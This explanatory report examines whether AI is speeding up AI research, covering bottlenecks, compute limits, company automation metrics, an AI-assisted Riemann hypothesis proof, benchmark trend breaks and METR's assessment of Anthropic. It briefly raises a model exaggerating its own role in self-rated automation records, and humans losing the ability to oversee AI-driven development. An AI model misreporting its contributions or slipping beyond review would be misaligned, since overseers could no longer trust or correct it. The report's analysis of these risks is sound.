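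Anthropic has already seen human review become a bottleneck of this kind as its engineers produced more code. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Claude now reviews proposed changes as well, and Anthropic estimates that such reviews would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

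### Working around a bottleneck

Amdahl's law assumes that every project needs the same tasks in the same proportions, but people change how they work when one task becomes much faster. Suppose a researcher spends five days choosing an experiment and five days carrying it out, and half of her experiments lead to an improvement, so she makes one improvement every 20 days. Then AI lets her carry out experiments 100 times faster. If she otherwise works as before, each improvement takes 10.1 days, which makes her about twice as fast, as the law predicts.

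She could also spend only half a day choosing each experiment and accept that one in ten will succeed. Before she had AI, this would have been a bad plan because each improvement would have taken 55 days. Now each takes 5.5 days, which makes her 3.6 times as fast as she was originally. Faster experiments have partly replaced careful thought, so the bottleneck matters less than the law suggests.

Such changes also make it easy to overstate what AI has contributed. In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors at Anthropic. The engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years, but Anthropic gives them as an example of work that wouldn't have happened otherwise, so they didn't save anyone four years. A commenter on Redwood Research's blog similarly argues that people who simply worked faster would write less code than people with AI do, because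 they would spend more of their time on other things.

### Computing power as the limit

The researcher's new method needs much more computing power because she now runs almost two experiments a day instead of one every ten days, about 18 times as many. If her laboratory has only enough chips for the old number, she can gain only by choosing better experiments. Even if every one succeeded, she would be just twice as fast as before.

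A shortage of chips would also reduce the large final speedup in the table. Suppose that waiting for computers to finish takes up 20 percent of a project, and that AI can't shorten the wait. Research could then go at most five times as fast. Automating the last 1 percent of the work that people did would speed up research by about 4 percent instead of doubling its speed.

OpenAI calls compute a "gating factor" that may become more important as other bottlenecks shrink, and some of its own data support this. In August 2026, it restricted work on models in the class of GPT-6 Astra for security reasons. In the following week, those models used 59.2 percent less compute in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analyzed, but other models took up about 85 percent of the compute this freed. Researchers evidently already had other uses for it. The data don't show how valuable those uses were,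 and people may find uses for spare compute even when compute isn't their bottleneck.

Anthropic expects that if AI could build its own successors, the pace would depend on the supply of compute and on how quickly AI found more efficient methods. These efficiency gains are the main argument against a hard limit, because a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments if each needs less computing. AI is very good at finding such savings. Anthropic tests every new Claude model by having it speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

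Anthropic warns against reading these figures as gains in real training, because they depend heavily on how inefficient the original code was. Savings also get harder to find, and *r* measures whether AI would find them quickly enough.

Researchers can save computing power by testing ideas on small models, but the results don't always carry over. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents worked 800 hours in total, used about $18,000 of compute, and closed 97 percent of the gap between what the weak supervisor could do alone and what the strong model could do when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers had closed 23 percent in about a week. But the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

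Computing power seems more likely to limit how much research speeds up than to prevent any speedup. To estimate the limit, we would need to know how much of a typical project is spent waiting for chips, and neither company's report gives that figure.

### What people still do

On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It next aims to build an "automated AI researcher" by March 2028, which would also set its own research questions, according to Fortune (2026). AI already does roughly the work of the intern, and the additional work expected of the researcher is roughly what still holds automated research back.

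By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday in the research organization. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* cautions that this ratio measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent can run all night on something that turns out to be useless.

People also had to help with the longer tasks. OpenAI looked at tasks that would take a person four to eight hours and that agents had completed successfully in the previous six months. More than half had needed at least one human intervention. These figures exclude failed tasks, so agents completed an even smaller share of all such tasks alone.

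OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning was a very small fraction of it. This is limited evidence that the agents do little planning, because the plan for a month's work may fit on one page while the code fills thousands. But the company says directly that people still set its research priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

#### Anthropic's index

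Anthropic published a different measure on September 17. Its R&D Automation Index rates the company's AI research on a scale that Epoch AI developed. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the levels that matter most:

- At AL0, people work without AI.
- At AL3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction.
- At AL4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises.
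- At AL5, AI finds the problem, decides what to do, develops and tests a solution and puts it to use, with no person involved.

The share of work that Claude leads rose from under 1 percent in February to 26 percent in August. More than 90 percent was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings from internal records such as Slack messages. If Claude tends to exaggerate its part in the work, the index will be too high. The increase is more reliable than the level, provided that any exaggeration was equal in both months.

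In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary calls the figures the "clearest indication yet" that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But the index measures who does the work, and the effect on speed depends on how much human time AI saves at each level. Suppose AI saves nine-tenths of people's time on work it leads, half on work where it collaborates, and none on the remaining tenth. With AI leading 26 percent of the work and collaborating on 64 percent, people would get through 2.2 times as much as they would without AI. If AI led all of that 90 percent, they would get through 5.3 times as much, and the remaining tenth would take up more than half their time.

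#### A test with the answers hidden

The most detailed evidence about what AI can't do comes from outside the companies. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data a model receives no longer resemble earlier data. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and further credits for experiments. One of each paper's original authors then graded the agent's attempt.

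The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired crashing servers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers, and the only technical problem they couldn't solve was a bug in their harness. Nine of the 11 project collaborators who made a prediction beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. But the graders gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

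Poor judgment caused most of the trouble. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the authors' own, but gave up the most ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticized the drafts, the agents added caveats instead of rethinking their experiments. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, so they weren't held back by a lack of resources. GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes when it tried one of the questions in a different harness.

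Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the attempts, and they may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Models released since then may do better. Kirgis and colleagues add that they don't know how much progress at the leading laboratories depends on open-ended research of this kind, as opposed to steady improvement on known measures. Anthropic thinks most of it is steady improvement. It argues that ideas as important as the transformer come years apart, and that in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks and fix it.

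The agents' judgment might also improve faster than these results suggest. Their own AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts, and it never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. If AI is better at recognizing bad research than at avoiding it, developers could use its verdicts as a reward in training. But both papers were bad, so it's unclear whether the reviewer would have recognized a good one.

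Anthropic's data on judgment are similarly mixed. The company collected 129 moments at which its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and asked them for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared each suggestion with what the researcher had done. It rated the model's suggestion better 51 percent of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64 percent for the best model of April 2026. In 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, it rated the models' suggestions better only about 20 percent of the time. Claude may therefore be good at rescuing a project that has gone wrong, but a laboratory that let it overrule researchers who were doing well would usually get worse results.

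The same family of models did much better on the problem of weak supervision, where people had chosen the question and written the scoring rules, so the agents could tell from their scores whether they were getting closer. In the NeurIPS test, the agents had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer.

### Mathematics in the autumn of 2026

Mathematics gives an unusually reliable measure of AI's ability, because a computer can check proofs written in Lean. Christiano's claim that the mathematics AI helped produce in October surpassed that of the previous decade is a personal judgment. But in November, AI helped prove what many considered the most famous open conjecture in mathematics.

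On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude's help. The hypothesis, from 1859, is that the points where a certain function equals zero all lie on one line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, it limits how far the number of primes can differ from mathematicians' estimates. Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code instead of an ordinary paper. He said a printed version would be far too long for any person to check, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*.

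#### How far the proof has been checked

Lean can check that each step of a proof follows from the ones before it. As IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* points out, experts also have to confirm that the code states the right problem and contains no hidden assumptions. The checking program could also have a bug.

Within a day, the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, had certified the statement and the proof. *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (unwire.hk, 2026) reports that the statement was identical to Mathlib's existing definition of the Riemann hypothesis. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, confirmed that all 175,187 files compiled and that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

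To guard against bugs, the communities ran the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these have been formally proven to be unable to accept an incorrect proof, according to Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and found no errors.

An error is now very unlikely, but official recognition will take longer. On November 22 the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the hypothesis as unsolved. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. The certified result covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis only for a family of functions called Dirichlet L-functions.

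#### The human part

Alpöge worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search towards certain approaches while Claude proposed and developed arguments, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that he also credits Claude with a specific idea about how long to make one chain of constructions in the proof, and admits that he has not mastered some of the mathematics involved. Alpöge works for the company that sells Claude, but he does not claim that Claude did the research autonomously, since a person chose both the problem and the general direction.

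Understanding the proof is now the slow part. Machines certified it in a day, but Alpöge himself doesn't yet follow every argument. Rubinstein published a draft explanation, and a rewrite cut the code to about 76,000 lines. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) credits the rewrite to Luke Sernau and collaborators, while Mowshowitz credits Anthropic's use of Claude.

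A proof can be checked in Lean without any person checking that its formal statements match the mathematical claims. On November 23, in the same week, Anthropic and OpenAI separately released Lean-checked proofs of a 1979 conjecture, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem. Anthropic acknowledged in its paper that only AI readers had judged whether its formal statements matched the claims. For the Riemann hypothesis, by contrast, Mathlib already had a definition that people had vetted.

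AI's results are much harder to assess in physics, where no program can determine whether a theory is true. Also in November, a physicist on OpenAI's reasoning team posted an 83-page paper on quantum gravity that he had developed with Astra. VentureBeat describes the paper as unverified and actively contested.

### Could machine learning follow?

Christiano asks what would happen if machine learning surged as mathematics has. That surge would produce better AI instead of theorems. Patel argues that AI doesn't need a wide range of skills to start it. He notes that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't edit his videos. A system good only at AI research could still have successors that are good at many other things. This is a strong reply to anyone who expects any weakness in AI to delay the research threshold, because a weak skill slows the research only if the research needs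 it.

Machine learning differs from mathematics in ways that may matter more. A training method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, as the project on weak supervision showed, whereas a correct proof stays correct. Mathematicians have also accumulated precisely stated problems over centuries, while AI researchers have to work out many of their questions as they go, which the agents in the NeurIPS test did badly. Training experiments also take longer and cost more than checking a proof.

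Machine learning research, however, may not have to wait for people to understand its results, because a training method can improve a model even if nobody knows why it works. BetaKit reports that Christiano expects large parts of AI development to become "extremely hard" for people to follow soon, so that they will have to rely on AI to measure and review other AI. This could remove a human bottleneck, but laboratories would also lose one of their main ways of noticing that something had gone wrong.

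Some parts of machine learning already resemble mathematics in having a clear score. One is making training code run faster, where Claude went from 3-fold to 52-fold speedups in under a year. If work of this kind makes up three-quarters of AI research, automating all of it would make research at most four times as fast. To speed research up further, AI would have to get better at deciding which experiments are worth running.

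## Finding a break in the record of AI progress

If AI made research several times faster, new models would also improve faster, and outsiders could look for the change in published test scores. They might find a discontinuity (a single advance well above the past trend) or a break in trend (a lasting change in the rate of progress).

If a score has been rising by 10 points a year, one model could add 30 points at once, after which progress continues at the old pace, or the pace could double to 20 points a year. In both cases the score is 60 points higher after three years, so comparing only the first and last scores can't show which happened. The difference matters because after six years the gain is 90 points with the one-time jump and 120 with the faster pace, and the gap keeps growing.

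### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, measures a discontinuity by how many years ahead of the earlier trend it came. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) gives an example in which a measure of a technology was 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year, and a new invention raises it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took only five, so the invention came 95 years early.

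AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* applies the idea to chess programs, whose best rating jumped in 2007 by a bit over five years of progress at the earlier rate. If the programs had been gaining, say, 50 rating points a year, that would be a jump of slightly more than 250 points. But the group's full study of the ratings from 1984 to 2018 lists no discontinuity, because it counts only jumps of more than ten years' progress.

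The hard part is deciding how the past trend would have continued. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. If ship sizes had been growing linearly or exponentially, it was around 400 years early. But the sizes of British warships, which AI Impacts used as a stand-in for all ships, followed something closer to a hyperbola, a curve that gets steeper and steeper as it nears a fixed date. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Similarly, people who already expect AI progress to accelerate will see smaller jumps in the same scores.

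### Ten large jumps in history

AI Impacts examined 38 trends it thought likely to contain jumps. It measured each jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled, and found jumps of at least ten years in 20 trends and at least a century in 15. Some of these jumps may only reflect patchy data. In 12 trends, a jump of at least a century clearly stood out from earlier progress, and ten events produced these jumps. Grace (2020) suggests possible causes of the jumps in *Discontinuous progress in history*.

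| Event | What jumped | Possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of structures | Start of a much faster trend |
| *Great Eastern* | Ship size | One engineer's ambition |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | Cable replaced ships |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | The first cable had failed within about a month |
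| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing | Planes finally had the range |
| George Washington Bridge | Bridge span | Very valuable crossing; new theory of bridge design |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | New physics; huge investment |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | Army gave up accuracy for range |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering a weapon | Crossing an ocean unpowered requires great speed |
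| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | New class of materials; start of a faster trend |

The first transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' first plane could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly the average speed of the fastest ocean liner in 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But planes took another 16 years to reach that range, and they got faster in the meantime, so the first one able to cross was about four times as fast as the best liner.

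AI's uneven skills could produce an AGI moment in the same way, if one missing skill held AI back. AI Impacts replies that new technology can usually work alongside people before it replaces them. An AI that can do 90 percent of a project can leave the rest to a person, whereas a plane that can fly 90 percent of the way across the Atlantic is no use to its passengers. This reply is weaker for work that is hard to divide.

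#### How far the survey supports a low prior

AI Impacts calls the base rate of large discontinuities "extremely low" and isn't convinced by the arguments that AGI will be an exception, though it considers the question open. In the trends it studied, an average of 1.4 percent of new data points were clear jumps, each equal to a century or more of progress at the previous rate. This probably overstates how often technologies jump, since the group looked for trends with jumps in them.

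The type of measure also seems to matter. Jumps equal to at least a century of progress appeared in 11 of 16 measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship, but in none of the six measures of how well a product did its main job. Engineers can break a record for one feature by sacrificing others, as the builders of the Paris Gun did, but suddenly improving the whole product is harder. A broad measure of AI ability is closer to the second type, although six examples are very few.

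However, thresholds of ten and a hundred years are too high for a field that moves as fast as AI. At a recent pace of 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), ten years of progress would be 150 points, while GPT-5 scored only 24 points higher than GPT-4. A model that came two years early would be a 30-point jump, larger than that gap, but it would not be counted in the survey. The historical record is therefore a good reason to doubt that AGI will arrive a century ahead of trend, but it gives little evidence about a jump of a year or two, which could be enough for an AGI moment.

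It also doesn't show that breaks in trend are rare. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before the 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year afterwards. The doubling time for book production in Western Europe fell from 104 years to 43 shortly after the invention of the printing press. AI Impacts notes that even an intelligence explosion would not strictly be a discontinuity.

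### One scale for many tests

To look for a break in AI progress, researchers need a measure that works for many years. Most benchmarks don't, because models reach the top scores within one to three years. The ECI gets around this by linking benchmarks together, using a method from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It gives each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D*, and assumes that

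score = 1/(1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where *α* says how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50 percent. If *α* is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty scores 73 percent, two units above it 88 percent, and three units above it 95 percent. The last unit of improvement adds only 7 percentage points to the score, because the benchmark has become too easy.

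A computer then searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that predict scores closest to the real ones. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. No model has to take every test. If some models have taken both an easy test and a hard one, their results show how much harder the second is, so the method can place models that took only one of them on the same scale. Epoch AI sets the units so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

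The formula contains no dates, so it doesn't presuppose steady progress or an acceleration. It assumes that one number can describe a model's capability, which is reasonable because scores from different benchmarks mostly rise together. However, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability would suggest, and worse on one that involved images.

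A more basic objection is that the formula determines what counts as an equal step. *General capability*, an essay on measuring AI, compares the ECI to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A straight line on the index may therefore not mean steady progress in any deeper sense, and a gentle curve may only reflect the choice of scale. But if the slope suddenly doubles on one date, it will also double on any other scale that stretches or squeezes the index smoothly, because the change of scale affects the slopes just before and just after that date equally. However, it is hard to tell a sharp break from a gentle curve with only a small number of models.

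### The break in 2024

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* covers 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025. Epoch kept only the 17 that set a new record on the index. It then fitted two connected straight lines for each of 5,000 possible break dates and chose the date with the smallest errors, April 8, 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards. Epoch's headline figure is an acceleration of 90 percent, while these two slopes give about 85 percent.

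The evidence for some acceleration is fairly good. When Epoch redrew its sample 2,000 times, two lines fit better than one in 80 or 90 percent of cases, depending on how heavily the test penalized the extra complexity. The size and date of the acceleration are much less certain. The 90 percent interval for the new pace runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times the old one, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024.

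Even that interval ends just before OpenAI released o1-preview, its first "reasoning model", in September 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch thinks they probably contributed a lot to the acceleration. The date may be early because Epoch required the two lines to meet. If progress jumped and also became faster in September, connected lines could fit the jump only by starting to climb more steeply beforehand.

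Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) later tested this more directly by fitting eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checking how well they predicted the next six months. On three of the four measures, separate lines for reasoning models and other models predicted best. Reasoning models showed a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast, so the change in 2024 seems to have been both a discontinuity and a break in trend. However, several other accelerating curves predicted nearly as well.

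The fourth measure came from WeirdML, a set of machine learning problems on which a model gets five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. It showed no acceleration. The reason may be that developers didn't train their models for such conditions, or that WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect.

The 2024 speedup more likely came from researchers finding a better way to train and run models than from AI speeding up its own development. *METR Time Horizons now 10x/year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the extra speed will fade in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizable share of spending on computing power. The public index had neither slowed much nor sped up again by September 1, 2026, when Epoch put the pace since September 2024 at about 14 points a year. However, METR found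 a 1.9-fold rise in the pace at Anthropic since October 2025.

### METR's time horizon

METR measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can do. It has skilled people do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that predicted chance is 50 percent.

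A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI can work alone. The AI usually finishes such tasks several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each one. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes on the original tasks. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

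The pace of progress on this measure depends heavily on where the trend starts. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for the original set of 170 tasks and a new set of 228. The last column converts the new figures into growth per year.

| Start of trend | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
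| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

A break in 2024 would produce this pattern, but so would a trend that had been curving upwards all along. The line from 2024 is also based on few models, since only 11 in the new results set records over the whole period. If there was a break, comparing 196 days with 89 understates it, because the long trend includes the fast recent years. If there wasn't, starting the line in 2024 because it looks steepest from there will overstate the current pace.

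The measured rate of progress also depends on the choice of tasks. Switching to the new tasks shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131, even though the models hadn't changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The estimates for long tasks are especially shaky, because METR timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more and estimated the rest. On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 has a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729.

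A later reading is similar. Dror Poleg's chart of METR's results to April 2026 gives doubling times of about 188 days for the whole record and 129 days since 2023. METR had corrected a statistical mistake in March. When it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A sharp acceleration beyond that point would therefore be very hard to see on this measure.

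The ECI and the time horizon agree quite closely. Ho and colleagues found that a model's capability on their scale explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of its horizon. This agreement makes it unlikely that the 2024 acceleration comes from a quirk in one method. But AI may not have accelerated at everything, since both measures lean towards mathematics and programming.

### How long a break takes to show

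Even a perfect test can't reveal a change of pace immediately. If the index has been rising by 15 points a year and individual models typically score 2 points above or below that trend, a judge might wait for a score 4 points above it, twice the usual scatter, before suspecting a change.

If the pace doubles, the score gains 15 extra points a year and is 4 points ahead after about three months. If the pace rises by only 20 percent, the score gains 3 extra points a year and takes 16 months to get that far ahead. In general, the delay in years is twice the scatter divided by the extra points per year.

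This is too optimistic because it assumes the judge knows the old slope exactly. Epoch's 90 percent interval for the slope since 2024 runs from 13 to 18 points a year, a standard error of about 1.5. The projection of the old trend could easily be off by 1.5 points after one year and by 3 points after two, so waiting increases the uncertainty along with the signal. With a 20 percent rise, the signal never reaches twice the combined uncertainty, no matter how long the judge waits.

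Real accelerations may also be gradual, as Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* points out. The table shows how long a judge would wait in each case. The last column assumes that the judge knows the old slope and that the pace takes a year to rise to its new level.

| Rise in pace | Old slope known | Old slope uncertain | Gradual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 16 months | Never | 22 months |
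| 50 percent | 6 months | 7 months | 12 months |
| 100 percent | 3 months | 3 months | 9 months |

New records are also infrequent. Epoch's 17 record-setting models came out over four years, or about one every three months. Announcing a new era three months after the change would mean relying on roughly one model. Waiting for two more to confirm the result would push the announcement to about nine months after the change.

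Judges don't know the date of the break in advance, so they have to search for it. Even if the trend hasn't changed, any one check has about a 2.5 percent chance of finding results above it by at least twice the usual scatter. If a judge checks ten possible dates and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 22 percent. To bring that back to 2.5 percent, the judge would have to require a gap of 2.8 times the scatter, which lengthens the wait to detect a doubling from three months to four and a half, and a 20 percent rise from 16 months to 22. Neighboring dates share most of their data, so searching adds less delay than in this example, but it still adds some.

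Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data. When the pace of every model doubled, the method detected the change within two to three months at a moderate level of noise. Detection took about four times as long when the noise rose eightfold, from half the moderate level to four times that level. The method did not detect a fourfold or eightfold acceleration much sooner than a doubling, perhaps because it still needs enough new models to be released.

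That speed came with many false alarms. In simulations without any acceleration, the method reported an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. Someone who thought there was a 10 percent chance that the pace had doubled should raise that to only about 23 percent after an alarm, even if the method never misses a real doubling. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate further.

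When they applied the method to real data, they also found a break in April 2024, with an acceleration of 1.95 times, just short of the twofold threshold they had set. A judge who followed their rule strictly would have reported no acceleration, but the estimate is far too uncertain for the difference between 1.95 and 2 to matter.

### Errors that hide or imitate a break

Several problems with the data can make progress look faster or slower than it is:

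- Saturated benchmarks make it look slower. Models near the top of a test have little room to improve, and faulty questions can keep even a perfect model below 100 percent.
- Changed task sets can push the result either way. METR's new tasks lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 percent and raised GPT-5's by 55 percent, so the trend between them became steeper.
- Different harnesses can also push it either way, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 showed. When METR ran its old tasks with new testing software, the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 minutes to 164, while that of OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78.
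- Tuning models to the tests makes progress look faster. Developers have put special effort into mathematics and programming. Their models may really have become much better at both, but people would be wrong to assume the same gains elsewhere.
- Leaving out unreleased models makes the frontier look lower than it is, and can make progress look slower.

A constant error, such as every score being 5 points too high, raises the trend line without making it steeper. An error can look like a break only if it changes, for example because developers start tuning their models much harder or testers switch to a better harness. So before accepting a break, a judge should check whether anyone changed the tests around the same date. Rerunning old models on the new tasks with the new harness helps, but METR could do this for only 14 of its 33 models, partly because companies had withdrawn some of the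 others.

The same reasoning applies to unreleased models. If a company always releases a model six months after building it, outsiders see the correct rate of progress, six months late. But if the delay grows from six months to twelve over a year, outsiders see only six months of the company's progress in that year, so its pace could double without changing the rate in the public record.

Companies have more reason to hold models back as the models become more dangerous, so the public record may be least reliable when an acceleration matters most. Mowshowitz reports that, on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI, including recent unreleased models raised the estimate of the company's acceleration from about 1.7 times to about 1.9 times.

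## Testing one laboratory for acceleration: METR's study of Anthropic

Outsiders can correct for unreleased models only if a company shows them its internal scores. Anthropic did so when it let METR study how much AI was speeding up its research. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on November 5, 2026. It is the fullest attempt so far to judge whether a laboratory has reached a research threshold, in this case a doubling of the pace of progress.

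### What METR could see

METR's assessment ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether a bottleneck would prevent further acceleration.

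METR held about 15 interviews with key employees and got most of the data it asked for. The list that Mowshowitz quotes includes benchmark scores for internal models, the efficiency of training methods over time, the compute used for training, headcount, records that credit particular employees with particular advances, spending on AI agents, and staff surveys. Anthropic refused a few requests because it considered the information too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason. Two Anthropic researchers spent a lot of time collecting and analyzing data for METR. An outsider could hardly make sense of the company's records without such help, but it meant that METR depended partly on Anthropic's own experts to find and explain the evidence.

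METR took no payment but had free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly for data analysis. Anthropic was also about to go public, in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It isn't obvious which result the company would have preferred, since fast progress appeals to investors but crossing its own safety threshold invites scrutiny.

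Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions, disclose the redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material, which they did. Readers know what METR concluded and roughly what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't retrace the reasoning. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR admits that the public has to trust its judgment more than would be ideal.

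### Twice the earlier pace

METR concluded that by October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. The conclusion applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer program or a language model can grade. Its main supporting measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The press has quoted several ranges for the acceleration, and they describe different things:

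| What METR estimated | Main estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Overall pace on well-specified tasks, in METR's judgment | About 2 times | 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise METR |
| Rise in AECI scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times | 1.5 to 2.8 times (95 percent interval) |
| The same rise under other analysis choices | | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The rise when models from all developers are included | 1.4 times | |

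The 95 percent interval covers only the statistical noise in one way of analyzing one index. The range from 1.3 to 3 better shows how uncertain METR is about the pace itself, because it also reflects doubts about the index. But the range is a judgment. Brinsa (2026) writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most of the METR staff who worked on the assessment accepted the doubling, so some presumably didn't.

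The comparison period begins within weeks of April 2024, when Epoch AI dates a speedup in the public record. If Anthropic shared in that speedup, its pace has doubled from an already high level. However, METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow for reasons that no longer apply, in which case part of the later rise is a return to normal.

This could also explain the lower figure of 1.4. If Anthropic's scores rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 points a year afterwards, the ratio would be 1.9. But if the models were really improving by 13.6 points a year in the earlier period, and Anthropic's early scores missed some of that, the ratio would be only 1.4. METR's other explanation is that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, so their scores distort the comparison. Only the first explanation implies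 that 1.9 is too high. Readers who can't see the internal scores have little basis for choosing between the two explanations.

#### A jump or a lasting change

Anthropic's unreleased models also affect whether the record shows a discontinuity or a break in trend. Mowshowitz concedes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. He thinks the internal models rule this out. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of them, which METR calls Models 2, 3 and 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

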